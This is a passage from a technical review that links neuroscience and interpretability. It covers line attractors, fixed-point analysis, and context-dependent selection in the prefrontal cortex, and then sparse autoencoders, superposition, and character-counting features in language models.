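Once the input $u$ stops, $x$ decays with a time constant of $\tau/(1-w)$. For $\tau = 100$ milliseconds:

| Weight $w$ | Time constant | Activity left after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 s | Almost none |
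| 0.95 | 2 s | 37% |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 82% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% |

At $w = 1$, the self-excitation exactly replaces what leaks away. Every value of $x$ is then a fixed point, and $x$ is a running sum of the input. These fixed points form a line attractor, the straight counterpart of the ring that tracks heading. The weight has to be very close to 1, because even at 1.01 the activity grows 2.7-fold every 10 seconds.

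In larger networks, patterns of activity behave like this single unit. Suppose two units excite each other with weight 0.99 and start at 3 and 1. Their average, 2, fades with a time constant of 10 seconds, while their difference fades with a time constant of 50 milliseconds. The activity quickly settles near (2, 2) and stays there for several seconds. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the eigenvectors of the weight matrix, meaning the weights scale them without changing their shape. The scaling factors, 0.99 and −0.99, are the eigenvalues, and each replaces $w$ in the formula for the time constant.

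### Searching for states that barely change

A trained network has a nonlinearity and hundreds of units, so a single set of eigenvectors cannot describe it everywhere. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for states where the network is at rest or nearly so, and describing its behaviour around each of them. They call the right-hand side of the rate equation $F(x)$ and define

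$$q(x) = \tfrac12\,\|F(x)\|^2$$

so $q$ is half the squared speed of the network's activity, up to the time constant. They run the network on its task, collect many of the states it passes through, and minimise $q$ from each one. The weights stay fixed during this search and only the state changes. Running the network forwards would lead only to stable fixed points, but minimising $q$ can also find saddles, which attract activity from most directions and repel it along one or a few.

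Near such a state, a small disturbance $\delta x$ approximately follows

$$\tau\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} = J\,\delta x, \qquad J_{ij} = -\delta_{ij} + W_{ij}\,\phi'(x_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. For the single unit, $J$ is simply $w-1$. If an eigenvalue of $J$ has a negative real part, the corresponding pattern dies away; if the real part is positive, the pattern grows. A pattern with an eigenvalue near zero persists, so it can serve as memory. An imaginary part makes the activity rotate.

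Sussillo and Barak also linearise around "slow points", where the state is not completely at rest, provided that the remaining motion is small compared with the effect of the disturbance. For example, the unit with $w = 0.99$ has only one true fixed point, at zero, but at $x = 1$ its $q$ is just 0.00005, so it barely moves during a task that lasts a second.

Their clearest example is a network of 1,000 units trained on the earlier task of remembering pulses on three channels. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and held the memories. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction, and these controlled the switching between memories. When Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of a pulse, the activity came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a large enough pulse carried it past the saddle to the next memory. Two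 fixed points with four unstable directions had no obvious use.

Another network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, which requires it to store two numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, only two of which were true fixed points. Each slow point had two eigenvalues near zero. As a check, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the one for the nearest slow point. The replacement stored a new pulse accurately (mean squared error 0.0067) but was less accurate at moving the previous pulse into second place (0.074).

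Both tasks were simple by design, and Sussillo and Barak left open whether the method would help with harder ones. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) later applied it to networks that judged the sentiment of a text, starting the search for fixed points from 10,000 network states. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) applied it to networks trained on many tasks. Because fixed points depend on the input, the paper mostly looked for them during periods when the input was constant.

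### Colour or motion

The best-known application to a brain concerns context-dependent integration. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) showed two monkeys moving, coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the direction of motion or the colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers, depending on the cue.

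Mante and colleagues recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 signals that may have combined several neurons, in and around an area that helps control eye movements. The irrelevant feature still affected prefrontal activity, and they found no evidence that the brain filters it out before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, as a common explanation had held. Single neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour, context and choice, but the population represented these variables along separate directions, except in one monkey, where colour and choice overlapped.

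They then trained a recurrent network on the task and found two features that explained how it selected the right signal, an approximate line attractor and a "selection vector". A model with three numbers shows how these work. Let $c$ be the evidence for a choice, $m$ the motion signal and $k$ the colour signal. In the motion context,

$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt} = m, \qquad \tau\frac{dm}{dt} = -m, \qquad \tau\frac{dk}{dt} = -k$$

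In the colour context, $k$ replaces $m$ in the first equation. Suppose a flash of dots sets $m$ to 2 and $k$ to 5. Both signals then decay at rates that don't depend on context. In the motion context, $c$ gains whatever $m$ loses, so it ends up 2 higher. In the colour context, it ends up 5 higher. With no further input, $c$ stays where it is, because the states with $m = k = 0$ form a line attractor.

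The final change in $c$ is the product of the input, $i = (0, 2, 5)$, and a selection vector $s$, which is (1, 1, 0) in the motion context and (1, 0, 1) in the colour context:

$$\Delta c = s\cdot i$$

The vector $s$ is the left eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue zero ($sJ = 0$), and the line points along the corresponding right eigenvector. In a rate network the weights don't change between contexts, but the cue can still change $s$ because it shifts the units' activity to places where $\phi$ is steeper or flatter, and $J$ depends on this slope.

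A brain could get the same result by weakening the colour signal. With $s$ fixed at (1, 1, 1) and an input of (0, 2, 0), $c$ again rises by 2. The recordings make complete filtering unlikely, but a smaller change in the input could go unnoticed and still affect $c$ if it lies along $s$. Existing recordings cannot distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the input, according to *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (2025), which cites a study of rats by Pagan and colleagues, *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2025), for this point.

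Mante and colleagues showed that prefrontal activity resembles the network's, and that the irrelevant signal is present in both. They did not measure the selection vector in the cortex, which describes how activity changes after a disturbance. They recorded most of their neurons in separate sessions, so they had to construct the population activity by combining each neuron's average responses. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found that activity begins to rotate after an early phase of accumulating evidence, which a line of fixed points alone would not produce.

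### Fitting a small circuit to the recordings

Researchers can also analyse a model fitted to the recordings themselves, but this may not identify a single mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to monkeys' prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. In one, context effectively changed the connections within the network, and inputs grew briefly before decaying. In the other, context subtly changed the inputs.

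Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, wanted a model whose connections a person could read. They describe the activity $y$ of many neurons by a circuit with only a few nodes, $x$:

$$y = Qx, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \phi(w_{\text{rec}}\,x + w_{\text{in}}\,u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}\,x$$

Each column of $Q$ is the pattern across all neurons that corresponds to one node, and these patterns are orthogonal. The fit has to reproduce both the recorded activity and the behaviour $z$.

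The first test of this approach used a trained network with 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units. A circuit with eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice, explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data. The colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes, and the motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes. Suppressing the irrelevant signal is an old idea, but here the suppression happens inside the network.

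A trained network allows a further test because researchers can change its weights. Strengthening the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ in the small circuit corresponds to adding a multiple of $q_iq_j^{\top}$ to the large network's weights, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$. Langdon and Engel made such changes and confirmed the predicted effects on behaviour. This is much better evidence for the circuit's mechanism than the 96% fit, since a model with the wrong mechanism can also fit well.

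Langdon and Engel also fitted the monkey recordings that had shown little suppression in earlier analyses, and found a similar suppression mechanism. Both findings can be right. Suppose colour drives two neurons to fire at a rate of 10 each, but only the first affects the choice. In the motion context, the first neuron stops firing and the second still fires at 10. An analysis that measures the colour signal by weighting both neurons equally finds half of it intact, even though the remaining half can't influence the choice. Langdon and Engel used their trained networks to show that methods based only on correlation tend to pick up such irrelevant signals.

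Their case for suppression is strong in the trained network but weaker in the monkeys, where nobody has changed the corresponding connections. We also can't assume that all trained networks use suppression. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) applies the same method to several networks and argues that the units' nonlinearity influences which circuit a network learns.

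### An attractor that the circuit lacks

Fitted models have also suggested line attractors in places where no one had trained a network first. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, fitted a dynamical model to neurons in a part of the mouse hypothalamus involved in aggression. One pattern of activity in the model decayed far more slowly than the others, and its level followed the intensity of the aggression. As a measure they used

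$$\text{line attractor score} = \log_2\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2}$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two longest time constants. They counted scores above 1, where the slowest pattern lasts more than twice as long as the next, as signs of an approximate line attractor.

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed how such a score can mislead. They simulated two circuits that add up an input over time: a line attractor, and a chain in which each stage passes its signal to the next and no stage sustains its own activity. A chain of 100 stages with $\tau = 100$ milliseconds can hold a signal for about 10 seconds, although every eigenvalue of its weight matrix is zero. Each stage in the simulation was a pattern spread over many neurons, so the chain was not obvious from any single recording.

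They then fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to 5% of the neurons in each circuit. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had line attractor scores above 6, meaning the slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The chain's high score was entirely an artefact. Five stages of 100 milliseconds hold a signal for only about half a second, so a five-variable model can match a memory of many seconds only if one of its patterns has an eigenvalue close to 1.

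A calculation for a chain driven by noise shows where the false attractor comes from. Suppose researchers record only the last 25 neurons of a very long chain. The best-fitting model recovers the connections between these neurons correctly, but it lacks the input to the first neuron. That input has passed through so many stages that it changes slowly, and the neuron's own recent activity predicts it well. The model therefore replaces the missing input with self-excitation, whose weight approaches 1 as the chain gets longer.

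Qian and colleagues proved that a true line attractor with symmetric weights still looks like one when most of its neurons are unrecorded, provided that its memory is long enough. Finding a line attractor could therefore mean that the circuit has one, but a circuit without one could give the same result. In nonlinear networks they also found false fixed points and false oscillations, and all four fitting methods they compared got the attractors wrong. Adding hidden units to represent the unrecorded neurons did not solve the problem. A common rule, choosing the smallest number of hidden variables that explains most of the variance, makes the problem worse because it favours models that can't remember anything without an attractor.

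More neurons would help. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that a reconstruction from very few neurons can be far off even if the researcher already knows the equations. Knowing the wiring can help too. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted a model of a simulated zebrafish with and without a list of possible connections between two populations. Without the list, the model largely missed the input from one population to the other and relied on false loops within the second. The list gave no connection strengths, but with it the model recovered both the signs and the relative strengths of the connections. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) shows that even a model of a single neuron can recover hidden states without having the right mechanism.

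### Pushing activity along the line and off it

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, went beyond fitting a model to activity in the hypothalamus and stimulated the neurons that the model linked to the attractor. The equipment requires the mouse's head to stay still, which prevents it from fighting, so the mice watched other mice fight instead. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow pattern during fighting also did so during watching.

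After removing the other mice, Vinograd and colleagues used light to activate five neurons from the slow pattern for two seconds every 20 seconds. Activity along the slow pattern rose with each of the first three pulses, then stopped rising, and it did not return to its starting level between pulses. When they activated five neurons from a faster pattern, activity left the line but soon returned to about the same place. If they had first moved it along the line, it returned to the new place. Activating other, randomly chosen neurons moved activity neither along the line nor away from it.

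The persistent activity also spread to neurons that received no light. Activating a single neuron from the slow pattern raised the activity of other neurons in that pattern but had little effect on neurons in the faster pattern. Across eight mice, the strength of this coupling accounted for 87% of the variation in how slowly the activity decayed. This figure warrants some caution because the sample was small and the researchers compared several measures of coupling.

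The group's simulations could not reproduce these results with ordinary fast synapses. They needed signals that last about 20 seconds, perhaps carried by neuropeptides. The formula for the single unit shows why slow signals remove much of the need for accurate weights. To reach a time constant of 100 seconds, a network with $\tau = 0.1$ seconds needs $w = 0.999$, and lowering $w$ by 1% cuts the time constant to 9 seconds. With $\tau = 20$ seconds, the network needs only $w = 0.8$, and lowering $w$ by 1% still leaves a time constant of 96 seconds.

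*Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (2024), a related study of female mice, briefly inhibited the region when its activity was at different points along the line. Activity returned to the nearest point on the line each time, and a model fitted without the data from these periods predicted the return.

### Telling a line from a chain

These experiments show that the stimulated neurons can cause lasting activity, which no fit to passive recordings could establish. They make a line attractor much more plausible, but a chain could also sustain activity after a pulse. With slow signals, the chain would need only a few stages, since five stages of 20 seconds each would last about 100 seconds.

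A line attractor and a chain should respond differently to stimulation of chosen patterns. In a line attractor, activity settles into the same pattern whichever neurons receive the pulse, then fades without changing shape. In a chain, activity passes from one group of neurons to the next, and its duration depends on where it starts. If a chain has 100 stages of 100 milliseconds each, activity lasts about 10 seconds after a pulse to the first stage and about one second after a pulse to the ninetieth. To tell the circuits apart, an experimenter would have to stimulate several different patterns and follow many individual neurons until the activity fades. Measuring only the total activity along the slow pattern isn't enough, since it could stay high while the active neurons change. Stimulating each neuron in a connected pair separately would also help, because influence in a simple chain runs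 only one way.

If each stage of the chain is spread over many neurons, shining light on a few cells will start several stages at once. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely the stimulation must be targeted to tell the circuits apart. Including the stimulation in the fitted model may help. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which such a model recovers the hidden state up to a linear map plus a constant, the same freedom as in weak alignment. One condition is that the recorded channels determine the hidden state, which may not hold if important neurons are missing from the recording.

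Stimulation could also resolve the disagreement about colour and motion. In the formula $\Delta c = s\cdot i$, both $s$ and $i$ are uncertain when the dots provide the input, but an experimenter can set $i$ by stimulating the prefrontal cortex directly. Suppose a brief pulse moves activity by 2 along the motion direction in both contexts. In the motion context, the pulse should shift the choice signal by 2. In the colour context, it should have no effect on the choice signal if context changes the selection vector, but should still shift it by 2 if context only changes the inputs before they reach the prefrontal cortex. The experimenter would have to check that the pulse has the same immediate effect in each context, because the cue may also change how easily the neurons respond to stimulation.

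## Splitting activity into features

A selection vector or a line attractor describes a few variables in a network that performs one task. A language model handles so many topics that nobody can list its variables in advance. Interpretability researchers therefore use methods that identify candidate variables from the activity alone. Neuroscientists have begun to apply the same methods to neural recordings, especially those made while an animal or a person views natural scenes instead of a few laboratory stimuli.

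### Three features in two neurons

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activity space, and the directions overlap because there are too many for all of them to be at right angles.

In the smallest example, two neurons represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

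$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad f_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

To read a feature, take the dot product of the activity with the feature's direction and set negative results to zero:

| Active features | Activity | Dot products | After cutting negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
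| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is read correctly. When two are active, each is read at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel completely. Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is independently active 1% of the time, just one is active in 99% of the moments when any are, compared with 43% if each is active half the time.

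Brains could use this code if both neurons had a baseline rate of 1, but the extra firing would take energy. This is one reason brains might rely on superposition less than language models do.

### One pass through an encoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the directions without knowing what the features are. In the usual form, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives in similar notation, it computes

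$$z = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(x-b) + c\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

and training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

Here $x$ is the network's activity and $z$ holds the strengths of the features, which outnumber the units in $x$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions, which together form the dictionary. The constant $b$ serves as the baseline, and $c$ sets how strong a feature's signal must be for the feature to be active. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

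A sparse autoencoder computes all the feature strengths for an input in one pass. This is its main difference from the classical sparse coding that produced edge detectors, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the classical approach does not scale to modern language models.

The three-feature example shows how this shortcut loses accuracy. When the first two features are active, classical sparse coding looks for the smallest nonnegative strengths that reproduce the activity (0.5, 0.87). It finds strengths of 1, 1 and 0, reduced slightly by the penalty. The one-pass encoder cannot match this because no choice of weights and constant gives a feature a strength of 1 both when it is alone and when it is paired with either of the others, and 0 when it is absent.

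In Olshausen and Field's model, the neurons were themselves the sparse elements that described an image. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder instead treats neurons as the data to be explained, and features as the sparse elements behind them. Someone who applies a sparse autoencoder to a brain area is therefore assuming that the area's neurons are not already the right units of analysis.

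### Features in a decoder of mouse vision

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to POYO+, a transformer trained on calcium imaging of the visual cortex of 256 mice. In calcium imaging, a cell's fluorescence rises when it fires. POYO+ uses the recorded activity to predict what the mouse was seeing and how fast it was running. The researchers inserted the autoencoder just before the output layer, where it turned 64 numbers into 192 features. The best version kept 20 features active at a time and reproduced 88.5% of the variance.

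The main tests used stripes drifting in eight directions at five temporal frequencies. The transformer identified direction and frequency correctly about 45% of the time each, and more than 40% of the time with the autoencoder in place (chance was 12.5% for direction and 20% for frequency). The features were also more selective than the original 64 numbers. The median feature responded to 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and frequency (40%), compared with 90% for the median original number. Even so, 16 combinations is broad enough that few of these features can have a single narrow meaning.

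Removing the features tuned to one direction mainly impaired decoding of that direction, and this held across 12 separately trained autoencoders. Some features also indicated which type of inhibitory neuron the experimenters had imaged, although nobody had trained the transformer to identify it. When Freeman and colleagues removed the features associated with one type, SST cells, the accuracy of identifying SST recordings fell from 0.73 to 0.56. Accuracy for another type, VIP cells, did not change significantly.

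These features come from a decoder whose training required it to represent direction and frequency. The result on cell types is more informative, but experimenters image different cell types in different genetic lines of mice. Freeman and colleagues tested the classifier on recording sessions left out of the fit, so its accuracy could not come simply from identifying individual sessions, but other differences between the groups of mice could still have contributed.

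### Two parts of a dopamine response

A method from Harvard works on the recordings directly. Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, describe each neuron's activity as a sum of brief responses to events. Leaving out the step that relates rates to spikes, the model is

$$\text{rate}(t) = a + \sum_k\sum_s h_k(s)\,x_k(t-s)$$

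where $a$ is a baseline and each kernel $h_k$ is the time course of one kind of response. The code $x_k$ is zero except at the moments when that response begins, where its value gives the response's strength. If a kernel has the values 3 and 1, an event of strength 2 adds 6 to the rate in the first time step and 2 in the next.

The encoder uses the same kernels as the decoder and repeats an optimisation step many times. Like classical sparse coding, and unlike a one-pass encoder, it can therefore divide a signal between overlapping responses. *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*, which applied the method to smell, repeated the step 100 times.

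Tolooshams and colleagues used this method on 40 dopamine neurons in mice that received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of reward, sometimes after an odour. They used three kernels, one for the odour and two for the reward, and supplied the times of these events but not the reward sizes. One reward kernel had nearly the same strength for all reward sizes, while the other became much stronger as the reward got larger. They call the first salience and the second value. Only value behaves like the reward prediction error in temporal-difference learning, so averaging over the whole response, as most studies do, mixes the error signal with salience.

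As a control, they compared the value component with a plain spike count over the 600 milliseconds after the reward. The component tracked reward size better, even when they shortened the window to exclude the early spikes. In simulated neurons, 14 trials were enough to recover the kernels well.

The separation was less clean in 56 dopamine neurons recorded by calcium imaging. Fluorescence fades slowly, so the response to the odour was still present when the reward arrived. Tolooshams and colleagues needed three reward kernels for these recordings, and only the sum of all their strengths tracked reward size better than a simple average did. Researchers also choose the number of kernels, although they can check the choice on held-out data. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that with both his group's method and sparse autoencoders, people have to label the components, and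 it is unclear whether these are the true ones.

### Concepts in brain scans

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, looked for features in fMRI scans of eight people. Each person's data covered about 40,000 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) and responses to about 10,000 photographs. The study split the activity of each visual area using sparse autoencoders and three older methods: principal component analysis (PCA), nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) and independent component analysis (ICA).

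To find out what a pattern stood for, they took the 0.2% of photographs that activated it most and measured how many showed the same concept, with some allowance for rare concepts. AI models had drawn up a list of about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth", and labelled the photographs. One half of the data served to pair concepts with patterns and the other half to score the pairs. The table gives the average number of concepts per person that at least one pattern matched with a score above 0.5:

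| Method | Measured scans only | With predicted scans added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| NMF | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

The sparse autoencoder clearly did best on measured scans alone, but its advantage over ICA almost vanished when the researchers added model-predicted responses to 120,000 more photographs. The scores in the second column average measured and predicted responses, so some of the improvement may reflect regularities in the predicting model rather than the brain.

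Many of the patterns agree with what neuroscientists already knew. For example, an area that responds to bodies had patterns for surfing, tennis and tooth brushing. Pairs of people shared an average of 84% of the concepts found in that area, and all eight people shared 61%. But with so many concepts per person, a lot of overlap is expected by chance. Of the nine areas tested, only two had significantly more overlap than chance between pairs, while six had significantly more than chance across all eight people. Wasserman and colleagues say that confirming the new representations will take targeted experiments.

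*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) starts with a vision network rather than the brain. It splits the network's activity into features, then looks for voxels whose responses to the photographs match those of the features. This avoids fitting a dictionary to noisy brain scans, but it can attribute to the brain only features that the network also has.

### What a recording lacks

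Researchers can observe every unit of a language model without noise, run the model on as much text as they like, and rely on its weights to stay fixed. None of this is true of a brain, and the three-feature example shows how each difference causes problems.

If experimenters record only the first neuron, the second and third features both appear as −0.5, and no method can tell them apart. Noise can also make an inactive feature look active. When only the first feature is active, the dot product of the activity with the second feature's direction is −0.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each neuron pushes this dot product above zero 2% of the time, and noise twice as large does so 16% of the time.

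Drift, a gradual change in neurons' tuning over days or weeks, can be worse than noise because it is systematic. Suppose the whole code slowly rotates by 60 degrees. The first feature then produces the activity (0.5, 0.87), which the first and second features together used to produce. Applying the first day's dictionary would give two features at half strength, although the animal's brain still distinguishes the same three things.

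The amount of data also limits the size of the dictionary. Anthropic's study of character counting, discussed below, used a dictionary of ten million features. The scans in *BrainExplore* cover about 10,000 photographs per person, so the top 0.2% used to define a pattern's meaning are only about 20 images. Freeman and colleagues avoid part of the problem by pooling data from many mice in one transformer, whose activity researchers can sample freely. But they are then studying the transformer, which may organise the information differently from the mice.

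### Neurons or directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that the meaningful units are directions in activity space. Neurons with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of variables, seem to support this view. Rigotti and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, could still decode task variables from the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons selective for those variables.

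Neurons can show mixed selectivity with or without superposition. If a thousand neurons each respond to a different mixture of three variables, three directions fully describe their activity, and an ordinary regression on the three variables will find those directions. In superposition, a population represents more features than it has neurons, and only then does a researcher need a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons.

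Some evidence suggests that neurons' own axes also matter. Khosla and colleagues (2024) reported that brains and artificial networks share privileged axes, which are directions along which single units tend to line up. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one system's activity would not worsen the match between its units and the other's. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice between neurons, features and larger structures as a hypothesis to test.

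Interpretability researchers have recently reopened the question for language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activity. Around 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed.

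Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they used the wrong neurons. Each feedforward layer of a transformer applies a nonlinearity to each hidden unit separately, then mixes the results into an output. Researchers had often treated the output values as the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems give reason to expect this difference. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

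A neuron in a small circuit may still have more than one meaning. It could help with verbs in one sentence and with something unrelated in another, and a test on verbs alone would not reveal the second role. Still, the result shows that researchers can trace some computations without a dictionary. This is useful because dictionaries never reproduce the activity exactly, and the leftover error has no interpretation.

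### Building sparsity in

Another option is to train a network whose neurons are easy to interpret from the start. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its five layers had 8,192 hidden neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on their signal at any moment.

To measure how interpretable the neurons were, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what activated a neuron, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. The average accuracy was 0.866, where guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.605 for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well, and 0.667 for one with equally many neurons. The difference therefore came from sparse activity, not the larger number of neurons. They also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions.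 For 14 of them, at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the predicted word, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

They then trained a smaller, dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones. This superposition clearly resulted from compression, because the sparse layer did the same job with specialised neurons. Gao and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse instead of the activity, which also gave compact circuits.

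A brain area with many neurons, few of them active at any moment, is more like the sparse layer, so a sparse autoencoder may add less there than in a dense language model. The simplest test is to score the recorded neurons the same way as the features. *BrainExplore* did this with voxels, but each voxel pools so many neurons that the voxels' poor scores are weak evidence about single cells.

### Counting characters along a line

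*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, gives the closest match between learned features and a kind of neuron. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word fits.

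Researchers wrapped ordinary prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters and found ten features whose activity depended on the position in the line. Each was active over one range of positions, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and neighbouring ranges overlapped, so usually two features were active at once. Ranges further along the line were wider. Place cells cover a room in much the same way, with each cell active in one area and neighbouring areas overlapping.

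The ten features together trace out a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each of the 150 counts and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve within six dimensions, which capture 95% of the variance. Each feature marks a point on this curve, and the relative strengths of two neighbouring features give a position between their points.

To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers changed its activity on a 42-character line in a text about 50 characters wide. The next word and its full stop needed ten more characters, so the model should start a new line. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activity with the average for another character count was enough to change whether the model started one. Removing the six dimensions altogether had a large effect only where a new line was due.

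The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the width. Suppose both lie on a circle, with 2 degrees per character. An attention head can rotate the counts forward by 10 degrees, so that a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. The match between count $i$ and width $k$ is then

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (k - i - 5)\big)$$

For a width of 50, the dot product of the rotated count and the width is 0.17 at a count of 5, 0.77 at 25, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 45, just before the end of the line. Claude's heads rotate one curve onto the other in this way, and the curves' extra dimensions make the peak sharper. If the count and the width were each a single number, a head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count without marking any particular point. Several heads use different offsets, and together they drive features that respond at particular distances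 from the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features with boundary cells, which fire at a certain distance from a wall.

The tuning resembles that of place cells, but the model computes the count afresh at each token instead of moving activity along the curve from one token to the next, as path integration in an attractor network would. At each token, several attention heads attend back towards the last line break and estimate how many tokens have passed. They convert this to characters at about four per token and correct for unusually long or short words. The five main heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

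The tiling is not universal either. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested three other models on four quantities, including the depth of nested brackets and the size of numbers. They found place-cell-like features on a curve for quantities specified by the token itself. Quantities that depended on several tokens or on meaning gave more complicated or incoherent patterns. Claude's character count is an exception, since it depends on every token in the line.

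### Why dictionaries differ

The ten counting features also show why a dictionary is partly arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found counting features in dictionaries of every size they tried, but sometimes one feature split into several that also depended on line width.

The splitting follows from the objective. Suppose a population represents an animal's heading as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has to describe each point as a positive sum of a few directions. Three evenly spaced directions can do this, and rotating all three by any angle works equally well, so the random seed decides where they point. The size of the dictionary matters too. For a heading halfway between two directions, the strengths must add up to

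$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ/n)}$$

where $n$ is the number of directions. This is 2 for three directions, 1.15 for six and 1.04 for twelve. A penalty on total strength therefore always favours more directions, and the circle has no natural number of features.

Hu and colleagues cite evidence of both effects in real networks. Leask and colleagues (2025) found that the features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that individual features can change from one trained autoencoder to the next while the subspaces they occupy stay the same. Consistency also depends on the type of autoencoder. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that standard autoencoders gave more consistent features across seeds than some TopK versions.

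Even a consistent dictionary can be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that relies only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. Korznikov and colleagues measured the error directly in a sparse transformer where they knew which direction each neuron contributed. A sparse autoencoder given the correct number of features and sparsity reconstructed the layer's output with an error of only 3.8%, yet the average cosine between a true direction and its nearest match in the dictionary was 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. Random directions would reach roughly 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, did better at 0.709.

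Plausible labels are not enough to validate features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from an untrained network can score as well on such metrics as features from a trained one.

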